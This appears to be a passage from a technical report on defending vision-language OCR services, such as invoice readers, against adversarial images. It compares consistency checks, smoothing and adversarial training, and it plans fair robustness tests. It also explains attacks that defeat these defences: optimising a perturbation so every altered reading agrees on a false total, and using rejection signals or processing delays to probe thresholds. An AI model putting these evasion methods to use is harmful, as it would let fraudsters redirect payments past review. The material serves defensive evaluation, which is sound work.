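VALD flagged over 99% of the attacked images on LLaVA and 91% to 99% on Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer model. It wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of clean images, depending on the model. Under the same attacks, LLaVA with the adversarially trained encoder FARE scored only 0.517 to 0.586. Other researchers have attacked FARE with full knowledge of its weights, but VALD has not undergone a comparable test.

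An image that passes the first check needs one captioning call and takes 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds without the defence. An image that fails both checks needs eleven captioning calls and a call to the larger model, and takes 22.9 seconds. If 5% of clean images fail the first check, a clean image needs about 1.5 captioning calls on average.

An OCR service couldn't rely on the first check alone, because one altered digit may hardly affect the average features of a page. The service would then accept the page before making a second reading.

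The study comes closest to testing an adaptive attack when it uses a single alteration as the defence. M-Attack optimises its perturbation over random crops of the image. When Kadvil and colleagues used only cropping as the defence, the caption score under M-Attack was 0.359, the same as with no defence. With only blurring, it was 0.707. They mix several alterations for this reason, but they did not test an attack optimised against the whole mix or the feature check. Expectation over transformation (EOT) could be used to optimise an attack against both.

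Adding copies eventually made the results worse. Under M-Attack, the score rose from 0.532 with four copies to 0.673 with ten, then fell to 0.640 with twelve. Kadvil and colleagues explain that an error repeated in many captions no longer stands out as an outlier when the language model combines them. For one noisy photograph of two motorcycles, most of the copies produced captions that mentioned three, so the final caption did too.

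### Partial views and a prepared attacker

Partial-perception supervision (DPS), an earlier defence, also collects answers from partial views of an image. It gives these to the vision-language model as guidance while the model answers from the full image. Kwak and colleagues tested DPS on Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini against three transfer attacks, including their own captioning attack, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR).

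| Attack | No defence | DPS | DPS, attacker uses EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39% | 21% | 22% |
| FOA-Attack | 40% | 22% | 34% |
| Kwak and colleagues' attack | 49% | 24% | 37% |

DPS roughly halved the success rate of attackers who had not prepared for it. With EOT, two of the three attacks recovered at least half of that loss. They averaged over general image transformations on other models and had no access to the models under attack.

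Even so, DPS held up better than preprocessing alone. With EOT, Kwak and colleagues' attack succeeded 53% of the time against JPEG compression and 51% against blurring, slightly more often than with no defence. Comparing views therefore seems to add protection that a single altered reading lacks. The attacks had no access to the target models' weights, so these results don't show how well DPS would work in a white-box test.

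### Changing the question instead of the image

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) varies the question while keeping the image unchanged. A language model rewords the user's question in five ways and splits each version into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all fifteen. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a vote among the resulting five decides the final answer.

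The table compares this method with other defences on LLaVA, using questions about photographs and a white-box projected gradient descent (PGD) attack at 2/255. Without an attack, the undefended model answered 86% of the questions correctly.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack | Restored share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | n/a |
| Several sampled answers to the same question | 49% | 0.10 |
| JPEG compression | 68% | 0.56 |
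| Random changes to the image | 70% | 0.61 |
| PDA | 75% | 0.73 |
| Random changes and PDA | 80% | 0.85 |

Sampling several answers from the same image and question recovered almost none of the lost accuracy. JPEG compression alone recovered over half of it without any extra readings. PDA recovered more, without reducing accuracy on clean images, but it needs 15 calls to the vision-language model and, by Xu and colleagues' formula, 22 calls to a language model. In a timing test with a larger LLaVA model, PDA took 15.5 seconds per question, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A lighter version that only rewords the question and takes a vote took 5.5 seconds, but it recovered much less accuracy on questions about photographs.

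Xu and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which used EOT to average over the rewordings, the simpler questions or both. Accuracy fell from 75% under ordinary PGD to 72%, 70% and 74% respectively. Averaging over both should have matched the defence most closely, yet it reduced accuracy the least, so the attacker's optimisation was probably far from optimal. The basic attack was also weak. At 8/255, the undefended model still answered 39% of the questions correctly, whereas the stronger APGD-Ensemble attack reduced LLaVA's accuracy on general questions to zero in Malik and colleagues' tests.

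The prompt for full-page transcription can't be reworded much because the instruction is always to write out the text. A service could still ask about the most important fields separately, using differently worded questions such as "What amount is payable?" and "What is the last figure in the table?" A perturbation optimised for one wording might fail on the other, but an attacker who expected this could optimise for several wordings at once.

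### Agreement between different OCR models

In *Consensus Entropy*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied agreement between models making ordinary OCR errors, without adversarial attacks. After examining 210 vision-language models on OCRBench, a standard test of text reading, they argued that correct outputs cluster together while wrong ones scatter. Their method calculates a disagreement score from the edit distances between the models' outputs. If the score is 0.5 or less, it aligns the outputs and chooses the text with the most support at each position, giving more weight to models that agree with the others. If the score is higher, a stronger model receives the image and all the outputs and produces a new answer.

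The entropy formula can rate perfect agreement as slightly more uncertain than disagreement. In the paper's example, one of three readings of "Invoice" has a single wrong letter, and the entropy is about 1.096. Three identical readings would give log 3, or about 1.099. A service that builds its own check can avoid this problem by averaging the edit distances directly.

In a test by Zhang and colleagues, comparing two transcripts of a page worked better overall than asking a model to judge one. People graded transcripts of 1,000 PDF pages in four bands, from perfect to mostly incorrect, and the test measured how well each method predicted the band. With Qwen2-VL-7B as the second model, comparing its transcript with the original gave an average F1 score of 51.3, while asking it to judge the original gave 36.1. With GPT-4o, comparison was better at identifying the worst transcripts (65.4 against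 48.2) but worse at identifying the best ones (57.3 against 72.1). An average F1 score near 50 is low for a check used to decide which invoices a person should review.

Combining outputs also improved the text, which scored 902 out of 1,000 on OCRBench, compared with 888 for the best single model. Sending 7.3% of the inputs to a stronger model raised the score to 907. Computing the edit distance between two transcripts of about 1,000 characters took 0.0002 seconds, so the extra readings account for nearly all the added time.

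Strong agreement did not guarantee a correct answer. On a harder test with 10,000 questions, Gemini Pro averaged 0.52 out of 1 overall and 0.79 on the 1,041 answers with the strongest agreement.

Differences in style can look like errors. GPT-4o answered one question with a full sentence about the total on a receipt, while other models wrote only "11.90". After Zhang and colleagues removed the extra words, GPT-4o's accuracy on the answers with the most agreement rose from 84.4% to 93.0%. A service that compares page transcripts would also have to standardise tables, spaces and headings first, without removing the decimal points and minus signs that matter on an invoice.

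A check that compares only meanings has the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods that turn text into vectors representing its meaning miss small differences between characters. VALD compares captions this way, so it could treat two invoices with different totals as equivalent.

### Errors that several models share

Voting works best when models make different mistakes. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested a case where models tend to make the same mistake in *When VLMs Trust Context*. They generated 781 pictures of scenes containing a misspelt word, such as a sign that reads "ieopard" where the scene suggests "leopard", and asked 15 models to copy the exact text. Every model sometimes wrote the usual spelling instead, at rates from 8% to 59%. The images contained no adversarial perturbations.

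Cheng and colleagues then accepted an answer only when GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed exactly. This rule accepted answers for 474 of the 781 images, and 18 of those answers were wrong. Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, removed 165 correct answers and none of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models agree exactly | 474 | 18 | 3.8% |
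| Four models agree exactly | 309 | 18 | 5.8% |
| Three models agree after normalising the text | 493 | 28 | 5.7% |
| Four models agree after normalising the text | 327 | 28 | 8.6% |

The first three models wrote the usual spelling on 29.6%, 12.2% and 11.0% of the 781 images. If their errors were independent, all three would do so on about 3 images (0.296 × 0.122 × 0.110 × 781), but they did so on 16 of the images that the rule accepted. The other two wrong answers it accepted were errors of a different kind. The fourth model wrote the usual spelling on 44% of all the images, so it would have repeated about seven of those 16 errors if its errors were independent of the others, but it repeated all 16.

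Models share errors because some images are hard for all of them, and because models trained on similar text are biased towards the same words. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the models make, and once the remaining errors are shared, a stricter agreement rule mainly rejects correct answers.

Readings of altered copies can also share errors. Moderate blurring raised the average rate of rewriting across the 15 models from 26% to 37%. Readings of blurred copies could therefore agree on a plausible word that isn't on the page, and comparing them would make the false reading look more reliable.

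Cropping out the text's surroundings helped more than adding the fourth model. When Cheng and colleagues gave four models only the cropped word, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 30% to 6% and Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking's from 44% to 8%. Similarly, a second reading of only the cropped invoice total might be more independent than another reading of the full page. The service would first have to check that its model reads crops well, since GOT-OCR2 appears to read isolated lines badly.

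An attacker might exploit shared errors by choosing false text that is more plausible than the true text, such as a familiar supplier's name in place of an unusual one. There seems to be no published test of this.

### A precedent in speech recognition

The closest precedent for a system that outputs text is in speech recognition. *WaveGuard* (2021) introduced a check that transcribes a recording before and after altering it, and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much. The alterations include filtering, lowering the sampling rate and rebuilding the sound from a compact description of what people hear. The check reliably detected four published attacks on speech recognisers.

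The study also tested attackers who had full access to the recogniser and knew about the defence. They could bypass simple alterations such as filtering much more easily than a defence that rebuilt the sound from a compact description. This is probably because rebuilding discards detail that people hardly notice, so a perturbation has to become more audible to survive it and affect both transcripts.

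The nearest equivalent for a page is a learned cleaner that redraws the text. The cleaner in *TopoReformer* held up much less well against an attack that approximated its gradients. That test used the cleaner to repair images and did not compare readings from before and after cleaning. A comparison might have caught some of those attacks, because the attacker would have had to cause the same misreading both times.

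### How an attacker can make the readings agree

An attacker who expects K altered copies can optimise the perturbation so that every reading gives the same false text y:

minimise over δ:  L(x + δ, y) + Σₖ L(tₖ(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here tₖ is the alteration that makes copy k, and L is the token-level loss. If the service uses several models instead of several copies, the attacker adds up the models' losses on the same image. When the attack succeeds, the readings agree and the service gets no warning.

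Fooling every reading of a page is harder than fooling one. Suppose a perturbation produces a false total on 90% of altered copies. If failures were independent, ten copies would all give the false total only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. In practice, failures on similar copies tend to occur together, so the figure would probably be higher.

If the service requires all ten copies to agree, it catches the attack about 65% of the time in this example, but if it takes a majority vote, it almost always accepts the false total. Requiring full agreement also causes more false alarms on clean pages. If each copy independently misreads a clean total 1% of the time, at least one of the ten will do so on nearly 10% of clean invoices.

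An attacker may find it harder to get the same wrong reading from different models than from one model reading altered copies of a page, since Han and colleagues' watermarks rarely transferred between Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. Comparing models with the same type of vision encoder would probably give much less protection. An attacker with the weights of both Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 could still optimise an image against both, and nobody appears to have measured how often that works for OCR.

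If a system shows when it rejects an image, an attacker who otherwise sees only the output string can tell whether the disagreement between readings is above or below the threshold. The attacker can then look for the boundary between accepted and rejected images and move along it, as label-only attacks on classifiers do. A numerical disagreement score would help the attacker more, because it shows whether a change to the image brings it closer to the threshold, even when the decision stays the same.

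An attacker can also use rejections to test finished images. If 35% of the candidates pass the check, the attacker needs about three attempts on average. The service can make this harder by acknowledging every upload in the same way and sending suspicious pages to a person without telling the customer. A longer wait for the transcript could still reveal that an image was flagged, particularly if flagged images take ten times as long to process. The service could avoid this by returning all results after the same fixed delay.

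Some attackers may want to trigger the check. An untargeted attack that makes many pages look suspicious could overload the people who review them, even if no false transcript gets through.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service reads 1,000,000 pages, of which 100 contain an attack. A check that detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of clean pages gives the following results:

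- true alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- false alarms: 999,900 × 0.02 = 19,998

Only about one flagged page in 223 has been attacked. At two minutes per flagged page, a person would need about 670 hours to review them all, and the check would still miss ten attacked pages.

VALD's results show the same effect where attacks are much more common. When half of the images were clean, about 96% of the flagged images contained an attack. When 95% were clean, this fell to about 57%, although VALD still caught every attacked image in the sample. If only one image in 10,000 contained an attack, a 4% false-alarm rate would mean that only about one in 400 alarms was a real attack.

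For half the alarms to be real in the invoice example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.009%, or one clean page in 11,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a service would have to run the check on about 33,000 clean pages without a single alarm. Those pages would have to resemble its real workload, because thresholds don't always carry over to different images. Kadvil and colleagues found that thresholds set on one collection of photographs flagged more clean images in another.

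Requiring two checks to agree before flagging a page can reduce the review workload. Suppose a million pages include 100 attacks, and each check flags 2% of clean pages and detects 90% of attacks. If the checks' errors are independent, requiring both to flag a page leaves about 400 false alarms and detects 81 attacks. Real checks will do worse, because a faint or crowded page is likely to trigger both.

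False alarms are less wasteful if the check also finds ordinary OCR errors. If two readings of a faded invoice give different totals, a person needs to review it whether or not anyone attacked it. A service might therefore justify the check mainly by the everyday errors it catches, with protection against attacks as an extra benefit. It could also reserve the strictest checks for large payments, where two minutes of a person's time costs little compared with the possible loss.

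### Certified smoothing

The defences so far rely on tests against known attacks. Randomised smoothing can instead prove that no perturbation below a certain size will change the answer much. The original version is for classifiers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p > ½ under the noise, it stays the most common one for every change to the image with Euclidean length below

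radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The Euclidean length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

A vote of this kind doesn't suit whole pages, because noisy readings of a long page may all differ slightly. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extended the idea to structured outputs such as text and images. It looks for the smallest ball containing at least half of the noisy outputs and returns the output at its centre. For OCR, the distance could be the number of character edits between two transcripts. The similarity ratio ρ would not work, because the proof needs a true distance, which must be the same in both directions.

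Let c be the transcript at the centre, and let r be the Euclidean length of the largest change that the guarantee should cover.

1. Find a number of edits R such that more than Φ(r/σ) of the noisy readings lie within R edits of c.
2. If an attacker changes the image by at most r, more than half of the noisy readings must still lie within R edits of c. This is a property of Gaussian noise and holds for any model.
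3. The smallest ball for the changed image therefore has a radius of at most R. It also contains at least half of the readings, so the two balls must overlap, and their centres are at most 2R edits apart.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, r/σ is 1 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. If more than 84% of the noisy readings lie within 10 edits of the returned transcript, no permitted change to the image can move the output by more than 20 edits. In practice, the bound is looser because the service can only estimate the share of readings within that distance and find an approximate centre.

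The guarantee limits how many characters change, but not which ones, and twenty edits are enough to alter an invoice total. A service could instead apply the classifier version to the total alone and take the most common value, which would guarantee that this value does not change.

The size of a page creates a more serious problem. A 1024×1024 colour image has 3,145,728 values. If an attacker changes every one by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the change is

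(8/255) × √3,145,728 ≈ 56

With σ = 0.25, the certified radius stays below about 1. Even if 100,000 noisy readings all gave the same total, the service could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95. With 100 matching readings, the radius would be about 0.38. If a change of size 0.95 is spread evenly over the page, each value changes by only about a seventh of a grey level.

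Adding enough noise to close this gap would make the page unreadable. Certifying a radius of 56 with 100,000 readings requires a noise level σ of nearly 15 times the full pixel range. Restricting the attack to the 400×40-pixel strip around the total reduces the length of the change to about 7, but the required σ is still almost twice the full range.

Noise of 0.25 is about 64 grey levels, enough to hide a pale decimal point. Erasing a 2×2-pixel point that is 15 levels darker than the paper is a change of length 0.2, which can fall within the certified radius. The service could then guarantee that the attack won't change the total it returns, even though that total may already lack its decimal point.

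## Designing a test that compares the defences fairly

The published results for the three defences come from different models, tasks and attacks, so they can't show which one would protect an OCR service best. A fair comparison needs the same model, pages and perturbation budget for all three. DeepSeek-OCR is a sensible choice because its weights are public and Sun and colleagues have already planned much of the string-only half of the experiment. For invoices, the main score would be the share of pages where the model reads the total exactly right.

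### The grid

The test is a grid with one row for the undefended model, one for each defence and one for all three together. Each row faces the same six conditions at a budget of 8/255:

1. **No attack.** The model reads the original scan.
2. **Random noise.** The tester changes the pixels by as much as an attack would, but in random directions.
3. **String-only search.** The attacker uses only the returned text, with a fixed number of calls.
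4. **Transfer.** The attacker prepares the image on a related open model.
5. **Replayed white-box attack.** The attacker uses the weights of the undefended model, and the tester submits the same finished image to every row.
6. **Adaptive white-box attack.** The attacker has the weights, knows the defence and optimises the image against the whole system.

The last two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who test defences, treats resistance to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence as a minimum requirement that provides little evidence of resistance to later attacks.

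Each row needs a different adaptive attack. Against the adversarially trained model, the tester computes gradients from the new weights and includes at least one attack unlike the one used in training, because the model may have learned to resist only that one. Against a consistency check, the attack has to make every reading produce the same false total.

For randomised preprocessing, the tester uses expectation over transformation (EOT). The checklist recommends first fixing the randomness to a single value. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can reintroduce the randomness gradually and watch the success rate fall. Where JPEG compression breaks the gradient, the tester should use the smooth substitute only in the backward pass. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that using the substitute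 in both passes made the attack either useless or much weaker.

The string-only attacker should adapt too, by averaging repeated readings and trying larger probes. Otherwise the test would favour random noise.

The adversarially trained model needs its own control, because extra training on invoices could improve it even without any attacks. The tester should train a second copy on the same pages for the same number of updates, but without the attacks. The tester should also choose noise strengths and thresholds using a separate set of pages, to avoid tuning a defence to the test pages.

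### Controls for the string-only attack

Sun and colleagues planned a set of controls that would suit every row of the grid:

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Ten readings of the same clean page | How much does the text vary with no change to the image? |
| Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and blur | Would ordinary damage do as much harm as the search? |
| Noise at 64/255 and a blank white page | What do the scores look like when the model can hardly read anything? |
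| SPSA, a rival search, with the same number of calls | Is the main search any better than an existing method? |
| A separate count of empty outputs | Did the model misread the page or return nothing? |
| Three random seeds on five fixed pages | How much does the result depend on luck? |

Most of this work was unfinished when the pilot was published. The results for the rival search, the noise, JPEG and blur controls, and the blank page were still placeholders. The ten repeated readings had not been run, and the repeats with different seeds were incomplete.

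Random noise is a fair control only if it is as large as the attack. An attack often changes most pixels by nearly the maximum allowed, while ordinary Gaussian noise leaves many of them almost unchanged. In their watermark study, Han and colleagues matched the root mean square of the noise to that of the attack, after clipping and rounding, and averaged the results over three seeds.

If an attacked page made the parser fail, they scored the output as empty text, but they didn't count failures of their own computers as successful attacks. An OCR test needs the same rule, since a timeout on a busy server can look just like a crash caused by the image.

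### How many pages the test needs

None of the nine pages in the pilot met the rule for a successful attack. If the true success rate is p, the chance of nine failures in a row is (1 − p)⁹. The upper end of a 95% interval is the value of p at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/9) ≈ 0.34

The pilot is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 34%. To bring the limit below 5%, the tester needs enough pages, n, that

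0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.025, so n ≥ log 0.025 / log 0.95 ≈ 71.9

That means 72 pages without a single success. If the attack succeeds once, the requirement rises to 110 pages.

Comparing two defences usually takes more pages than this. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out a sample-size calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two defences on the same invoices. For each invoice, let the difference be +1 if only defence A reads the total correctly, −1 if only defence B does, and 0 otherwise. To detect an average difference of δ in 80% of experiments, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, the tester needs about

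n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of the differences) / δ²

Suppose only A is right on 15% of invoices and only B is right on 5%. Then the difference in accuracy, δ, is 0.10, the variance of the per-invoice difference is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the test needs about 150 invoices (n). If each defence were tested on different invoices, and the accuracies were 60% and 50%, each would need about 385. Testing both on the same invoices requires fewer because it removes much of the variation between easy and difficult invoices.

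Detecting smaller differences takes many more invoices. If the defences still disagree on 20% of invoices but differ by only five points overall, the test needs about 620 invoices. With 400, it can reliably detect a difference of about six points.

Four hundred invoices are manageable for most of the grid. A search with 181 calls per page would make 72,400 calls in each row, which would take about 100 hours at five seconds per call. A white-box attack would take about 113 hours on one machine at the 17 minutes per page that Han and colleagues needed for Qwen2.5-VL, and EOT with ten random versions per step could take ten times as long. According to the checklist, query attacks on classifiers often need more than 100,000 queries. At five seconds per call, 100,000 queries would take nearly six days per page. The tester could run such a long search on a few pages to see how much the 181-call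 limit matters.

### Why questions from one page stay together

If a test asks for the total, the due date and the bank account number on every invoice, an attack that distorts the whole page can spoil all three answers at once. Three wrong answers from one page are therefore weaker evidence than one wrong answer from each of three pages.

The design effect measures how much information this costs:

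design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per page, and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar the results on one page are. This ρ is unrelated to the similarity ratio with the same symbol. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Han and colleagues' smaller test set has 894 questions on 200 pages, or about 4.5 per page. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be about 2.7, and the 894 questions would give as much information as about 330 independent ones.

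Design effects can be much larger. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI systems that edit code, repeated each task 13 times and found design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. At the upper end, 13 repeats provide little more information than one. The study concludes that more tasks, not more repeats, would have helped. For an OCR test, this means adding invoices before adding questions or random seeds.

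The usual way to get an honest margin of error is to resample whole pages:

1. Draw 400 pages at random from the 400 in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take every question and every defence's result for each page drawn.
3. Recalculate the accuracies, the restored shares and the interface gaps.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Han and colleagues used this method to compare the two versions of their watermark attack on InternVL2.5. The grouped loss was ahead by 2.24 percentage points, with an interval from 1.14 to 3.37, so the small advantage was probably real. Resampling single questions would treat related results as independent, which understates the error, as *evalci* (2026) explains.

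The tester could instead use a statistical model with a separate effect for each page. However, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that such a model uses one pooled figure for how closely results on a page are related, even when this varies between pages. If invoices from one supplier share a template, the tester should resample suppliers instead of pages.

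Resampling also shows when a restored share is too unstable to use, because its interval will be enormous.

### A worked example

The invented numbers below show the share of 400 invoices whose total the model reads exactly right. Defence A resizes each page at random, and defence B is adversarial training.

| Invented results | No attack | Random noise | String-only search | Transfer | Replayed white-box | Adaptive white-box |
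|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Defence A | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Defence B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The checklist recommends counting a page as broken if any method available to the attacker breaks it. A string-only attacker has two methods, the search and the transferred image. To keep the example simple, we assume that the search never succeeds on a page where the transferred image fails, so the transfer column gives the string-only result and the adaptive column gives the white-box result.

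For defence A, the restored share is (0.89 − 0.75) / (0.95 − 0.75) = 0.70 against the string-only attacker and (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) ≈ 0.05 against the attacker with the weights. Its interface gap is (0.93 − 0.14) − (0.93 − 0.89) = 0.75. The same calculations give the other rows:

| Invented results | Restored share, string-only | Restored share, white-box | Interface gap |
|---|---|---|---|
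| No defence | n/a | n/a | 0.65 |
| Defence A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Defence B | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

A company that keeps its weights secret would probably choose defence A because it avoids the expense of retraining. A's two-point lead over B under attack is too small to confirm with 400 invoices. A company that runs a public model should choose B, because an attacker who guesses that the service resizes pages can reduce A's accuracy to 0.14. Compared with B alone, using both defences raises accuracy by two points under the adaptive attack but lowers it by two points on clean pages, so overall accuracy falls when most pages are clean.

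The interface gap needs the other columns beside it. A defence that made string-only attacks more harmful would also narrow the gap.

Using the replayed-attack column alone would have greatly overstated defence A's white-box restored share, giving (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.85 = 0.80, sixteen times the figure from the adaptive attack.

### Signs of a misleading result

Replaying old attacks is still common. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence for CLIP on classifying photographs from 12 collections. The defence adds noise to each image, measures how far the features move, and uses that distance to set how much it corrects them. All the attacks targeted undefended CLIP. With the defence, accuracy was 58.5% at an attack budget of 1/255 and 59.8% at 16/255, compared with 3.4% and 0.02% without it.

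Accuracy that stays flat while the budget grows sixteenfold is a warning sign. It probably stays flat because stronger attacks on plain CLIP leave clearer traces for the defence to detect. The defence recognised 93% of attacked images at 1/255 and nearly all of them at 4/255 and above. An attacker who knew about the defence would try to avoid those traces.

In the same comparison, AOM, an earlier defence, scored 50.6% on clean images and 55.9% on images attacked at 1/255. An attacker would therefore have caused more errors by leaving the images unchanged. The attack pushes an image's features away from the correct label, so a correction that reverses this push may reveal the label.

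The researchers justify their method by assuming that attackers can download CLIP but don't know what the user has added to it. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) makes the same assumption. It may hold for some attackers, but it's risky for a service that fraudsters can probe for months. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obstructing the attacker's gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) later described attacks designed for thirteen more defences. Most of these attacks used a loss that gradient descent could lower more easily.

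A white-box attack that does less damage than a query attack is another sign of obstructed gradients. Averages can hide this, so the tester should look at the individual pages where only the query attack succeeded. If the white-box attack does more damage, the gradients may still be obstructed, because randomness often defeats query attacks as well.

Raising the budget to 128/255 is a simple check on the attack. With that budget, an attacker can turn black ink and white paper the same grey, which leaves nothing to read. If the model still gets totals right, the attack isn't working properly.

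An attack can also stop too early. On 200 document pages, Han and colleagues' grouped attack on Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 53% of the time after 100 updates and 85% after 150. The checklist's test is to double the number of updates and see whether the success rate rises.

Weak attacks can hide the difference between two defences. Malik and colleagues tested LLaVA on 500 photographs with questions that required outside knowledge. Under a single attack at 8/255, LLaVA scored 22.9% with the robust encoder FARE and 23.0% with another, Sim-CLIP. Under the stronger APGD-Ensemble attack, it scored 8.1% with FARE and 12.8% with Sim-CLIP.

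A report that leaves out the accuracy lost on clean pages can make a harmful defence look useful. For consistency checks, how the test scores flagged pages matters just as much. Suppose a check flags 300 of 400 attacked invoices, and the model reads the total correctly on 80 of the remaining 100. Counting flagged invoices as correct gives an accuracy of 95%, and leaving them out gives 80%, but the service has returned the right total for only 20% of the invoices.

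A fair report gives all three counts for both clean and attacked pages. It also plots the share of attacked pages flagged against the share of clean pages flagged at every threshold, so readers can compare two checks at the same false-alarm rate.

### What an operator would pay

The three defences cost money at different points:

| Defence | Before launch | For each page | On clean pages |
|---|---|---|---|
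| Adversarial training | Retraining, repeated for each new base model | Nothing extra | Possible loss of fine detail |
| Randomised preprocessing | Choosing a strength | Almost nothing | Harder to read small or pale print |
| Consistency check with three readings | Setting a threshold | Two extra calls and some human review | False alarms |

A company that rents its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it, so its choice is between the other two.

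The extra model calls for an output-consistency check may cost less than the manual reviews it triggers. Suppose a service reads a million pages, each call costs a tenth of a cent, and a two-minute review costs one dollar. Reading every page three times instead of once adds 2 million calls, or $2,000. If the check flags 2% of clean pages, reviewing them costs about $20,000. Halving these false alarms would save about ten times as much as removing one of the readings.

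A defence's largest drawback can be lost accuracy on clean pages. In the invented grid, defence A misreads two more clean totals in every hundred. If 100 of a million invoices contain a string-only attack, the defence prevents about 14 false totals and adds about 20,000 ordinary errors. It is worth using on every page only if a successful attack costs over 1,400 times as much as an ordinary error. For defence B against attackers who have the model's weights, the threshold is about 700 times.

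An operator could avoid most of this loss by using the defended model only for a second reading. The service would return the undefended model's text when both models read the same total, and send the page to a person when they don't. Clean pages also take little compute to test, since each needs only one call per model. If the two versions disagree on 4% of clean invoices, a test set of about 780 clean invoices is enough to detect a two-point loss.

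Human review should depend on how much money an error could cost. In the earlier example of rare attacks, about one flagged page in 223 contained an attack. If each review costs one dollar and the reviewer always notices an attack, checking a flagged invoice is worthwhile when a successful fraud would cost more than about $223.

The bank account number deserves the most attention, because changing it can redirect the whole payment and checking the arithmetic on the page won't catch the error. The service can compare it with the supplier's stored details and ask a person to confirm any difference. The total should come next, particularly on invoices where the subtotal and tax are missing or don't add up. Currency symbols and minus signs also need an exact check. Product descriptions and delivery notes are rarely worth a reviewer's time.
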